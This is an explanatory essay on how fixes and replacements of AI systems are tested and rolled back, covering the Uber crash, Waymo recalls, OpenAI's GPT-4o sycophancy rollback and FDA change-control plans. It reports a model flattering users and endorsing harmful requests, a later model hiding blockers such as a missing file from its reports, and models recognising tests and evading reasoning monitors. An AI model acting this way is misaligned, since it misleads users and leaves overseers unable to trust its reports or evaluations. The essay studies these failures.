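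The recorded speeds allow a rough estimate of when the car could still have stopped. The software could brake at up to 7 metres per second squared and had to build up to that gradually, so it needed about 42 metres to stop from 72 km/h. At 2.6 seconds before impact, Herzberg was about 50 metres ahead of the car, so a correct prediction at that moment would have been early enough. At 1.2 seconds she was about 22 metres away, and the car needed about 40 metres to stop within the software's limits.

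### Which module was at fault?

The software reported no sensor or system failure during the trip. One fault was within a single module. The perception module kept changing its label for a person pushing a bicycle across the road at night, and never classified them correctly. Engineers could have found this fault with a unit test that included enough such cases.

The more damaging fault lay between perception and prediction. The software discarded an object's history when its label changed, which makes sense only if a new label means a new object, but perception kept relabeling the same object. In contract terms, prediction depended on stable labels, which perception did not guarantee. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changed. With that change, perception could have passed on the object's sideways movement even while still switching its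 label between "vehicle" and "bicycle".

The one-second delay also came from a weakness elsewhere in the chain. Uber had added it because the software sometimes detected dangers that weren't there, and braking hard for each false alarm would have been dangerous. The captioning experiment revealed the same kind of hidden dependence, in which one module makes up for another's errors. After the delay, the software could brake hard only if that would prevent the collision altogether, not just to make it less severe. Uber changed that rule as well.

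Fortune (2019) reported Uber's estimate that the revised software would have started braking more than four seconds before impact. Investigators published the estimate, but it is weak evidence of how the software would handle other unusual pedestrians, because a company that knows the details of a crash can easily write software that avoids it.

Road testing had not exposed these faults either, although Uber's fleet had driven that route about 50,000 times and the operator had completed it 73 times. A system test can be repeated very often without including a case that exposes the fault.

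### The fallbacks that Uber chose

Uber relied on the operator as its main fallback in an emergency. She had looked down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving, and her phone was streaming a television show. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. The software gave her no warning when the one-second delay began, so even an attentive operator would have had to spot the danger unaided. The NTSB also criticised Uber for cutting the operators in each car from two to one, and for rarely checking what they did, although it had the recordings.

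The Volvo had another fallback, a factory-fitted emergency brake that used its own radar and camera to detect pedestrians. It switched off whenever Uber's software controlled the car. Volvo and Uber gave two reasons, both about interfaces. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could have misread each other's signals, and the brake module had no rule for which command to follow if both systems sent one.

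Volvo later ran 20 simulations of the crash with its automatic brake switched on, varying Herzberg's speed and angle. The brake came on 1.4 seconds before the expected impact. The car missed her in 17 cases, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear, and hit her at less than 16 km/h in the other three. Volvo assumed perfect sensors and a pedestrian walking in a straight line, so the real brake might have done worse. But the result suggests that hard braking in the last second and a half could have saved her life, even though the car could not have stopped within the limits Uber had set.

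The factory brake was simple and largely independent of Uber's perception system, the two qualities a backup most needs, though it was not a verified backup of the kind the Simplex architecture requires. Uber replaced it with a person whose attention nobody was monitoring.

### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, provides better evidence about repairs than the Tempe crash does, because it owns all its cars and can update their software within days. When Waymo issues a "recall", it files a report with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety, and usually changes the software, so the cars don't have to go back to a factory.

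| | School buses | Construction zones | Closed freeway lanes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First known event | 22 September 2025 | 11 April 2026 | October 2026 |
| Software fix installed | 5 to 17 November 2025 | 16 to 29 June 2026 | None by 30 November 2026 |
| Time from first event to start of fix | 44 days | 66 days | Still open |
| Restriction meanwhile | None | Limits on freeway driving, imposed twice | No freeway trips |
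| Similar incidents after the fix | Yes | Yes | Not applicable |

The school-bus fault is an unusually clear case of a change in one module causing a regression in another. US drivers must stay stopped while a school bus has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. Waymo's cars also had a feature that stopped them from blocking priority vehicles, including buses. Waymo explained in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that this feature had not caused such problems until a software release on 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' behavior. With the new predictions, the software sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, so the car drove on to clear the road.

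Nobody had changed the rule about blocking buses, and the new prediction method may well have been better on average. An integration test could have revealed the problem, but only if it included a stopped school bus and continued long enough after the car stopped. In Austin, Texas, one car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street.

Waymo's monitoring picked up the first known event, and in October its engineers traced a rise in such events to the combination. On 30 October the company decided to send out a fix without waiting for the next regular release. It installed the fix in stages after "successful validation", a phrase the recall report does not explain. The new software no longer prioritised getting out of a bus's way over staying stopped. By then, police had issued 12 citations for the behaviour. Waymo reported no collisions and said that the systems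 for detecting and avoiding people were working throughout.

The 44 days between the first event and the start of the repair were quick for a car recall, but slow by the standard of Drexler's argument for central correction, in which the fix arrives before a second copy of the software meets the same error. Waymo's fleet was covering about two million miles a week in October 2025, according to NHTSA, so it would have driven more than 12 million miles in that time. The Austin school district asked for more caution, and Texas authorities wanted Waymo to suspend service in school districts. Waymo refused because it believed its fixes were sufficient, as Axios reported in *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

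Incidents continued after the fix. The NTSB is investigating cases in Austin on 12 and 14 January 2026, about two months after the last car received it. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix was adequate, because most of the incidents it had identified happened afterwards (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026).

The repair may still have reduced incidents, even though most of those NHTSA counted came after it. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months before the fix was complete, and almost a year passed between the fix and the inquiry. If incidents had continued at a steady rate, about six in seven would have come after the fix, so a bare majority could mean that the rate had fallen. NHTSA has kept the total confidential, and the later incidents may have a different cause. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says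 Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) quotes Waymo's reply that it had received no citations since March. If that is right, the problem lasted for some months after the fix and then became much rarer.

### Construction zones and closed lanes

Waymo's freeway problems have been harder to fix. On 11 April 2026 one of its cars drove past signs closing a ramp and into a construction zone in Phoenix, and five more did so on 19 April. The company restricted freeway driving, then lifted the restriction after improving how its operation handled planned closures. On 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day.

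NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives two possible reasons why Waymo's cars entered freeway construction zones. Either the cars failed to recognise the zones, or they gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. The first is a perception fault. The second is a planning fault, which could occur even if perception had correctly identified every cone. Waymo's update addressed both faults and also made a car slow down when it detected that it might be in a construction zone. This third change is valuable because it does not require perception to be certain. Waymo also gave its remote staff more ways to help a car that had entered a zone. The recall report describes no tests of the new software.

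Freeway trips resumed from 25 June. Eight more incidents involving closed lanes occurred between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo released an update on 6 November to reduce the cars' exposure to such lanes, but days later three cars entered a coned-off construction area, as Wilkins (2026) describes in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*. The day after that, a car drove onto the shoulder to get past police who were deliberately slowing traffic.

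California's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its driverless operations there "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo stopped freeway trips nationwide and on 19 November filed a recall covering all 4,488 of its cars. On 30 November it still had no fix for the closed-lane fault, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the 11 autumn incidents.

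Cars entered closed freeway lanes after the April changes, the June software and the November update. The published reports do not give the number of freeway miles, so readers cannot tell whether the entries became rarer. The reports also don't establish that the cause was the same each time. A ramp sign, a gap between cones and a police car moving slowly across the lanes all mean that the road ahead is closed, but they look quite different. A fix that helps the software recognise one may not help it recognise the others.

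The clusters also show that cars in a fleet can fail together. Five cars made the same mistake in Phoenix on one day, seven did so in the Bay Area on another, and three more did so on 9 November. Drexler's central correction comes too late to prevent such common-cause failures.

Keeping the cars off freeways was the most dependable remedy, because a car that does not use freeways cannot enter a closed freeway lane. In effect, Waymo could not deliver the guarantee in the car's contract, so it narrowed the assumption about where the car would drive. It had taken the same approach earlier in the year after problems with flooded roads, when it tightened the weather limits and updated the maps as an interim remedy, according to NHTSA. A company that controls its whole fleet can impose such limits almost at once, but passengers lose part of the service while they last.

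The other November recall concerned intersections where police or other emergency workers direct traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer's directions before something temporarily blocked its view of the officer, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Waymo had a fix before it filed the recall, and finished updating its cars on 6 November. If the software dropped the instruction when it lost sight of the officer, the fault closely resembles the one in Tempe, where the software lost Herzberg's history whenever her label changed.

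### A good average and a bad fault

Waymo says its cars are involved in 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, Rivers reports. According to Claims Journal, the company also says its technology drastically reduces crashes that cause injuries and does better than statistically comparable human drivers. Waymo made these comparisons itself and chose the comparison group, but a 95% gap is too large to dismiss as a matter of method.

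The recalls are consistent with this record, but they still matter. None of the closed-lane entries injured anyone, so they had no effect on the injury rate, and a car that passes a stopped school bus when no child is crossing still adds to the total of safe miles. Freeways probably also make up a small share of those miles, because Waymo only began taking the public on them in late 2025. The average is the best evidence of how safe the whole system has been so far, but it is poor evidence of how safe the cars are in rare situations or will be with future versions of the software.

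### Separate modules or one network?

Some makers think the interfaces between modules are the problem. They train a single network on the whole task, from camera images to steering, so that nobody has to decide in advance what one stage should pass to the next. In early 2024, Tesla said in the release notes for version 12 of its driver-assistance software that one such network had replaced more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code for city driving.

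The Tempe crash is a strong argument for this side. Uber's software had enough sensor data to track Herzberg, but a hand-written rule discarded the useful part. A network trained on the whole task need not have such a rule, and could learn to respond to an object moving sideways into the car's lane without first classifying it.

Early experiments showed that a single network could steer a car. In *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (2016), Bojarski and colleagues at the chipmaker Nvidia trained a network on about 72 hours of driving. It then steered a car by itself for about 98% of a typical trip in New Jersey, not counting turns and lane changes. They counted each human intervention as six seconds without autonomy, so 98% means roughly one intervention every five minutes.

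Hu and colleagues (2023) offered a better test of training the modules together in *Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving*. Their system has recognisable stages for perception and prediction, but the stages exchange learned numbers as well as labels, and training adjusts them all to improve the final plan. On a standard collection of recorded drives, 0.31% of its plans led to a collision, against 0.71% for an earlier system. This benchmark is weak, because most of the drives are easy and a system tested on recordings never has to deal with the consequences of its own plans. In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2024), Li and colleagues showed that a simple network could score about as well using only the car's own speed and movement, with no information about the road.

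Makers who keep the modules separate rely partly on the argument that separate modules need less training data. In *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training* (2016), Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua of Mobileye, a supplier of driver-assistance systems, constructed cases in which a single network needs exponentially more examples than separate modules do to reach very high accuracy. Real driving may not resemble those cases, but a Waymo team had a related difficulty in *ChauffeurNet* (2018) when it trained a planner to copy human drivers. Thirty million examples were not enough, even with a separate perception module to prepare the input, and the team had to add artificial examples of the car drifting off course and colliding. This is stronger evidence against simple imitation than against training a single network on the whole task, which can also use artificial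 examples.

The school-bus recall is probably their best evidence. Within about a month of the first event, Waymo's engineers could name the change in prediction and the planning rule that had combined to cause it. The makers of a single network would have seen only that the car drove past the bus. They could have added school buses to the training data and tested again, but they could not have looked up which rule had taken priority. The recall is limited as evidence because incidents continued after the engineers found one cause. The Tempe rule was also readable, but nobody at Uber acted on it until someone had died.

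The two sides have moved closer together. In *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025), Waymo described a mixed design whose components pass each other learned numbers and can be trained together. The system also produces a readable list of objects and lanes, and a separate layer checks each planned path before the car follows it. Training the parts together may blur their roles, as Cao and Srinivasan found, and a checking layer that relies on the same list of objects cannot detect anything missing from that list.

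A check with its own sensors avoids that problem and can be fitted to either kind of system. The Volvo in Tempe already had one. To use it, Uber would have needed radars that did not interfere with each other and a rule for which command the brakes would follow.

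## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: tested changes, a bad combination and a rollback

Waymo took 44 days to start repairing its school-bus fault, partly because its engineers had to find the cause and write new software. In April 2025, OpenAI started withdrawing a faulty version of ChatGPT four days after its release began. OpenAI could act sooner because it already had a replacement, the version from the week before.

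The faulty version was an update to GPT-4o, then one of the main language models in ChatGPT. It made the chatbot sycophantic, meaning that it told people what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act on impulse and reinforced their negative emotions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* repeats an example from Bloomberg in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger and dizziness, and ChatGPT wrote them.

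| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI starts releasing the update |
| Friday 25 April | The release is complete |
| Saturday 26 and Sunday 27 April | Staff watch early usage and user feedback, and by Sunday they conclude that the model is not behaving as intended |
| Late on Sunday 27 April | OpenAI changes the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem |
| Monday 28 April | OpenAI begins a full rollback, which takes about 24 hours |
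| Tuesday 29 April | OpenAI publishes a short explanation |
| Friday 2 May | OpenAI publishes a longer one |

### What OpenAI combined

OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since launching the model in May 2024. For such an update, the company's engineers often make many small changes to the training, test each one separately, combine them in a single model and then test that model. The changes combined in the April update included ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory (what ChatGPT retains about a user from earlier conversations) and fresher data.

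The feedback change affected reinforcement learning, the last stage of training. In this stage the model writes replies, several reward signals score them, and training makes the high-scoring replies more likely. The signals measure whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the Model Spec (OpenAI's written principles for its models' behaviour), and whether users like it. When the signals conflict, their relative weights determine what the model learns.

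The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's replies. This feedback is often informative, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But people also tend to approve of replies that agree with them. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes how a model can learn to exploit the quirks of the people who judge it, so that its replies look better without being better.

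OpenAI first blamed the sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback. Three days later it gave a broader explanation, which it called an early assessment. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but together they may have made the model more sycophantic by weakening the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

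A made-up example shows how this could happen. Suppose a user describes a poor business plan, and the model can reply candidly or with flattery. Two training changes each add 1 point to the candid reply's score and 3 points to the flattering one's.

| Training | Candid reply | Flattering reply | Reply that training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 7 | Candid |
| With the first change | 11 | 10 | Candid |
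| With the second change | 11 | 10 | Candid |
| With both | 12 | 13 | Flattering |

The real changes were more complicated than this example, because fresher data and memory do not simply add points to a score. But the example shows one way such a failure can be easier to catch than Bob's access to the bank account, which neither update affected by itself. Each change alone cuts the candid reply's lead from 3 points to 1, so a test of either change would have given a warning if it measured the lead and not just which reply won.

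OpenAI's explanation is plausible, but its two accounts contain no results for models trained with each change alone. That comparison, which Zhang and colleagues ran for agents' updates, would show whether thettrouble came from the combination or from a single change. The thumbs signal alone might have caused most of it.

Engineers could not remove the thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal from the finished model the way they could remove an adapter. They could either retrain the model without the signal, which takes time, or restore the whole previous version and lose whatever the update had improved.

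### What each check showed

OpenAI did test the combined model before releasing it.

| Check | What it covered | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Fixed sets of tasks in areas such as mathematics, programming, chat and personality | Generally good |
| Expert testers | Experienced staff talked to the model and judged how it felt to use | Some found its behaviour slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style |
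| Safety evaluations | Mainly harm by malicious users, plus high-stakes questions about subjects such as suicide and health | Neither account gives a result |
| A/B test | A small number of users tried the new model, and OpenAI compared their ratings, preferences and usage | Users seemed to like it |

None of the release tests measured sycophancy, although the Model Spec explicitly discouraged it. OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but that research was not yet part of the release process. The company had tests for deception and hallucination (stating falsehoods as fact), but used them more to track progress than to stop a release.

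OpenAI therefore had to weigh good numbers against a vague objection from some testers. It released the update because users in the trial had responded well, and it later called this the wrong decision.

The trial was weaker evidence than it appeared because it measured users' approval, which the new training had also rewarded. If people give a thumbs-up to flattery, that bias distorts both the training and the test, which makes this a common-cause failure. A larger trial would have measured the model's popularity more precisely without revealing what made it popular. Feedback can also come too early, since someone may approve of a reply within seconds but need weeks to find out that the advice was bad. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* acknowledged that the company had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

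The expert testers were the most independent check, because they didn't rely on a fixed list of tasks or on the model's popularity. Even in hindsight, it is hard to judge whether OpenAI should have listened to them, because the accounts don't include how often testers had felt the same unease about versions that turned out to be harmless. A company that stopped every release over such a remark might release very little. The testers' objection would have been much harder to dismiss if someone had turned it into a measurement, for example by giving the old and new models a hundred bad plans and counting how many each one praised.

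### Finding the fault and replacing the model

OpenAI's staff found the problem by monitoring how people used the model and reading their feedback, so users in effect ran the test that the release process lacked. Users had little reason to suspect a new version, because OpenAI expected the change to be subtle and had not announced it prominently.

The first of OpenAI's two remedies was to change the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. OpenAI could make this change within hours, and it said the new prompt reduced much of the harm. But the weights stayed the same, so the model kept its learned tendencies and now had instructions to resist them.

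The second remedy was the rollback, which took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new problems. The prompt change was therefore useful mainly as a stopgap, like Waymo's decision to keep its cars off freeways while it worked on a fix.

Neither remedy could change the replies that people had already read. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, so if one in 100,000 had made a serious decision because of a flattering reply, that would have been 5,000 people. OpenAI did not publish an estimate of the harm. The old conversations also remained. When a user returns to one, the model receives the earlier replies as input, so the restored version could have continued a conversation in which the withdrawn version had endorsed a bad idea.

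### New rules for releases

OpenAI announced several changes to its testing:

- Problems with behaviour, including hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality, can now stop a release. This applies even if the only evidence is an indirect measure or testers' impressions, and even if the A/B test looks good.
- Tests for sycophancy become part of the release process.
- Some updates will go first to volunteers who want to give direct feedback.
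- Hands-on testing will count for more in the final decision.
- The company will announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

OpenAI also planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction when it trains on users' feedback. The first rule on the list is the most valuable because it changes what the company does when the evidence conflicts. In April 2025, the company had no agreed way to let a concern it hadn't measured outweigh a good score.

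OpenAI's more recent release documents show wider testing. *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), its safety report for an incremental update that October, has sections on mental-health conversations with simulated adversarial users, cases that real users had flagged, and deceptive interactions with users. However, the list of tests alone does not show which failures would have stopped the release.

OpenAI has also stopped a model before release. On 28 September 2026, it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Withholding a model wastes a good deal of its developer's work, but the public keeps a version it already knows and there is no release to roll back.

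### GPT-6.2 Astra: repairing the model from outside

The next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, did go on sale on 17 November 2026 with a known regression. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* compares it with GPT-6 Astra, its predecessor on the market. The two scored about the same on most alignment tests, and the new model took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests it more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked its work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, covers such omissions under the heading "blocker deception".

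This kind of omission is a particular problem in a modular system. Suppose an agent has to add up a company's sales for the year and cannot find the file for March. If it reports the total for the other eleven months without mentioning the gap, the number is still in the right format, and nothing about it would make the next module reject it. A person who reads only the agent's report would not notice the gap either.

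OpenAI substantially reduced the omissions by adding instructions in Codex, its coding agent. The fault was in the model, but the company changed the harness around it. Such instructions are easy to remove, and they affect the model's other abilities much less than retraining would.

The repair also works only where the instructions are present. OpenAI sells the same model through its API, which lets other companies build it into their own software, and those companies do not automatically get Codex's instructions. A customer who reads that the problem is much smaller in Codex could wrongly assume that it is smaller everywhere. The relevant test therefore combines the model with the instructions that the customer's own product will use.

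Such a repair can also become the kind of hidden dependence that Nushi and colleagues found in their captioning system. An engineer who later shortens Codex's instructions might delete a sentence that seems unnecessary and bring the omissions back. If a future model reports obstacles properly without being told to, the old instructions might make it report trivial ones too. To avoid both mistakes, developers would have to record which fault each instruction corrects and repeat the test with and without that instruction whenever the model changes.

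OpenAI found that the new models were easier to jailbreak, or trick into answering requests they should refuse. It then made another adjustment, changing the boundaries of what the models would refuse in high-risk areas. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), this only partly solved the problem.

Mowshowitz also doubts that equal scores mean equal safety. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, its score overstates how well it behaves at other times, and two versions that differ in how well they recognise tests are hard to compare. Nobody has established how much this effect changed the scores. The possibility still makes the regression in reporting obstacles more credible than the equal results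 elsewhere, because a model trying to look good would have had good reason to mention the missing file.

### When the old version is the best replacement

After a bad update, the previous version is usually the best-tested replacement available. OpenAI had updated GPT-4o roughly every two to three months, so the version it restored had probably been in use for weeks, by far more people and for far more purposes than any trial could include. Its faults were familiar, and developers had adjusted their prompts and software to it. A hurried new version could have introduced other regressions.

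A company can lose the option to roll back if it has deleted the old version or shut down the computers that ran it. Customers who rent a model have even less control. Kim found many applications whose developers changed models only after the provider had retired the old one. Even if the old model is available, engineers may have changed the memory format or the tools since the last release, so restoring it would create a combination that nobody has tested. It is therefore safest to restore a version soon after replacing it, as OpenAI did.

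The old version may also have faults that made the update desirable. OpenAI had been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o before April 2025, so the rollback probably returned users to a milder form of the problem. The choice to roll back would be less clear with GPT-6.2 Astra. Going back to GPT-6 Astra should make the agent more open about obstacles, but would also bring back the higher rate of improper actions in workplace tasks. Mowshowitz considered GPT-6 Astra badly misaligned too. GPT-6.1 Astra is not an alternative, since OpenAI judged it unfit for release.

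A rollback suits a serious fault that the earlier version didn't have. If the earlier version is worse in other important ways, a company may do better to keep the new one and restrict the tasks it can do until the fault is repaired. For example, if an agent hides obstacles, separate software could check that every file a task needs is present before the agent starts.

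## US medical-device rules: approving a replacement model in advance

OpenAI and Waymo could release their fixes as soon as they judged them ready, but US medical-device makers often need permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) first. The FDA authorises a device as it stands at the time of review, and the manufacturer generally needs a new review before making any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Retraining a device's model can easily be such a change.

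This slows repairs. One route for changing a high-risk device, the 180-day supplement, is named for the time the FDA has to review it. If a hospital buys a new scanner and the model starts missing tumours, patients are worse off every month the old model stays in use. *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a white paper from a surgeons' society, warns of bottlenecks that could keep improvements from patients. But skipping the review is also risky, because a retrained model can be better on average and still miss cases the old one caught, and a doctor may not notice.

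The FDA's solution is the predetermined change control plan. When a manufacturer applies to sell a device, it also describes the changes it expects to make later and how it will test them. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, it has in effect approved the test for a replacement model before that model exists. The manufacturer can then make the planned changes without another application, as long as it follows the plan.

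### The law behind the plans

The FDA proposed the idea in a 2019 discussion paper, according to *A decade of review in global regulation and research*. Congress gave it a legal basis in December 2022, now *§ 360e–4* of the U.S. Code. The FDA may accept a plan only if the device is safe and effective without any of the planned changes, so a manufacturer cannot sell an unsafe or ineffective device on the promise of fixing it later. The FDA can also set performance requirements for the changes and require the manufacturer to notify people if the device does not work as intended under the plan.

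Another provision guards against gradual decline. Many makers bring a device to market by showing that it is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. If the older device has a plan, the new device must be compared with the version the FDA reviewed, not a version changed since then under the plan.

The FDA finalised its guidance on change control plans for AI devices in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) keeps the same three parts of a plan: the planned changes, the methods for making and testing them, and an assessment of their impact. Brown and Szewczyk explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (2025) that the August edition also covers labelling and the changes that still need a new application.

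The guidance is a set of recommendations, but a manufacturer must follow its own plan once the FDA has authorised it. In the December 2024 edition, the FDA warned that departing from a plan would generally make the device "adulterated" and "misbranded", legal designations that allow the agency to seek a seizure or a court order.

### The three parts of a plan

The first part, the description of modifications, lists each planned change and the performance it should achieve. The FDA recommends limiting the list to a small number of specific changes. Typical changes are retraining on new data, accepting images from more makes of scanner, and improving results for a group of patients with few examples in the original data. The manufacturer also states whether people or software will make the updates, how often, and whether every device will get the same one. A plan can also cover a device that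 adapts to each hospital, but the manufacturer has to explain which local conditions justify a change.

The second part, the modification protocol, covers four stages for each change:

1. **Data.** The manufacturer explains how it will collect new cases, establish the right answer for each, and keep the test cases away from the people developing the model.
2. **Retraining.** It states what will trigger retraining, such as a shift in the incoming data, and which parts of the model may change.
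3. **Testing.** It fixes the measures, the statistical tests and the pass marks in advance.
4. **Release.** It explains how it will install the update, inform users, revise the label and monitor the results.

The FDA also recommends that the protocol commit the manufacturer to recording any failure to meet a pass mark that the manufacturer cannot resolve, and to not making the change that failed. The manufacturer may repeat the test if an investigation finds a cause unrelated to the plan. This is reasonable if, for example, someone loaded the wrong files, but it leaves some room to explain away a bad result. Rollback is less prominent, appearing among the questions the FDA lists for manufacturers to consider, where it applies.

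The third part, the impact assessment, sets out the benefits and risks of the changes and how the tests will control the risks. The FDA also gives hypothetical examples of what a plan would and would not permit.

| Device | Permitted under its plan | Needs a new application |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive-care monitor | Retraining to reduce false alarms while still detecting about as many emergencies | Claiming to predict emergencies before they begin |
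| Skin-lesion software for doctors | Running on more smartphones whose cameras meet a set standard | Using a heat-sensing camera, or selling a version for patients |
| Ventilator software | Retraining for patients with one condition, following the protocol | The same retraining with a different method of deciding the right answers |
| Software that checks feeding tubes on X-rays | Retraining to find more misplaced tubes | Looking for collapsed lungs as well |

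The ventilator example is the strictest. The FDA had agreed to the change itself, but the manufacturer could not apply the agreed reference standard and used a different one, so the agreed test no longer applied.

### Several changes and the whole device

The FDA's recommendations address compositional failure. The FDA recommends that the manufacturer's impact assessment compare the device after each individual change with the unchanged device, then consider how the changes affect one another and what their combined effect is. The test protocol should cover the entire device, where applicable, after each change and with the changes combined.

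The manufacturer should also compare each new version with both the original device and the version it would replace. If a plan let each update detect up to 2 percentage points fewer cases than the version before it, the detection rate could fall by 10 points over five updates even though every update passed. Comparing each version with the original would reveal the decline.

Three planned changes can produce seven combinations, not counting the unchanged device. A manufacturer that introduces the changes one at a time releases only three new versions, so if it tests each one before release, it tests every combination that patients encounter. This is far more manageable than checking a self-updating agent's harness. The advantage shrinks if hospitals receive different updates, because all seven combinations may then be in use.

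"The entire device" includes hardware and other software. One of the FDA's examples is an ultrasound machine whose model highlights possible abnormalities and adjusts the machine's settings during the scan. Retraining the model to find more abnormalities could change how it adjusts those settings, and therefore the images it receives. A test on stored images would miss this. The FDA therefore asks manufacturers whether tests on stored data are enough, whether users need to try the device, and how they will check the effect on the hardware.

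The manufacturer writes the impact assessment before the new models exist, so it is a forecast of how the changes will interact. Only the later tests can show whether the forecast was right.

### Fibresolve: an updated lung-scan model

Fibresolve, made by IMVARIA, helps doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which is lung scarring with no known cause. It analyses CT scans and estimates whether a patient has this disease or one of more than 200 other lung conditions. The FDA authorised the first version in 2024, together with a plan for changing it. IMVARIA staff and other researchers describe the first update in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026).

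Version 1 used only the scan. Version 2 combines version 1's result with that of a second network, which also uses the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity (how much air a person can breathe out after a full breath). If the breathing measurement is missing, the device falls back on version 1 alone.

The update had to meet the same targets as the original device:

- **Sensitivity**, the share of patients with the disease whom it identifies, had to be above 30%.
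- **Specificity**, the share of other patients whom it correctly rules out, had to be above 80%.

Each result had to be clear enough that chance was an unlikely explanation. Version 2 also had to be "non-inferior" to version 1, which meant showing that neither figure had fallen by as much as 10 percentage points. If version 2 had missed these targets, IMVARIA could not have released it under the plan, and version 1 would have stayed in use.

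The researchers ran both versions on the same 300 patients. They also reported results for the 137 with thin-slice scans, the detailed kind that Fibresolve is intended for.

| Correct results | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| All patients with the disease (83) | 34 (41.0%) | 37 (44.6%) |
| All patients without it (217) | 188 (86.6%) | 191 (88.0%) |
| Thin-slice scans, with the disease (40) | 22 (55.0%) | 23 (57.5%) |
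| Thin-slice scans, without it (97) | 80 (82.5%) | 82 (84.5%) |

Version 2 passed. Its gains are small enough to be due to chance, but the plan required only that it be no more than slightly worse than the previous version.

According to the published figures, the two versions disagreed on 10 of the 300 patients and version 2 was right about six more patients overall, so it must have corrected eight errors and introduced two. The same calculation for the thin-slice scans gives five corrections and two new errors, so both new errors occurred on the scans that matter most. Two new errors among the 222 patients whom version 1 had got right is a low rate, which suggests that the replacement was safe.

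The pass marks were lenient, though. Version 1 identified 41% of patients with the disease, so version 2 could have scored nearly 10 points lower and still passed, despite finding almost a quarter fewer cases. The thin-slice group was also too small to show by itself that version 2 met the specificity target, since the 95% confidence interval ran from 76.0% to 90.4%. And the update did not fix a known weakness. Both versions found only 11.8% of patients who had the disease but whose lungs still worked fairly well.

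The choice of test patients is another weakness. They came from studies and registries that enrolled people between 2005 and 2018, and IMVARIA had already used them to validate version 1. The developers trained neither version on these patients. But if a company tries several candidates on the same test set and keeps the best one, part of that candidate's score is luck. The FDA asks manufacturers that reuse test data how they will prevent this kind of bias. Data from new patients would have provided stronger evidence but taken longer to collect.

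### How many devices have plans

*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports that only 28 of the 168 AI devices the FDA authorised in 2024 (16.7%) had a plan. Fifteen of the 28 were in radiology, where manufacturers can often test a new model on stored scans. By mid-2025, the FDA had authorised more than 1,247 AI devices in total, according to *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models*.

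These are counts of plans and devices, so they do not show how often manufacturers have used their plans, how many retrained models failed, or how much sooner repairs reached patients. Evidence on patients' health is also missing. The Fibresolve study compared two versions on old cases, so it cannot show whether doctors made better decisions with version 2.

Other regulators may adopt the method. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum has finalised principles for doing so, as RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* reports.

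### The European Union's rule

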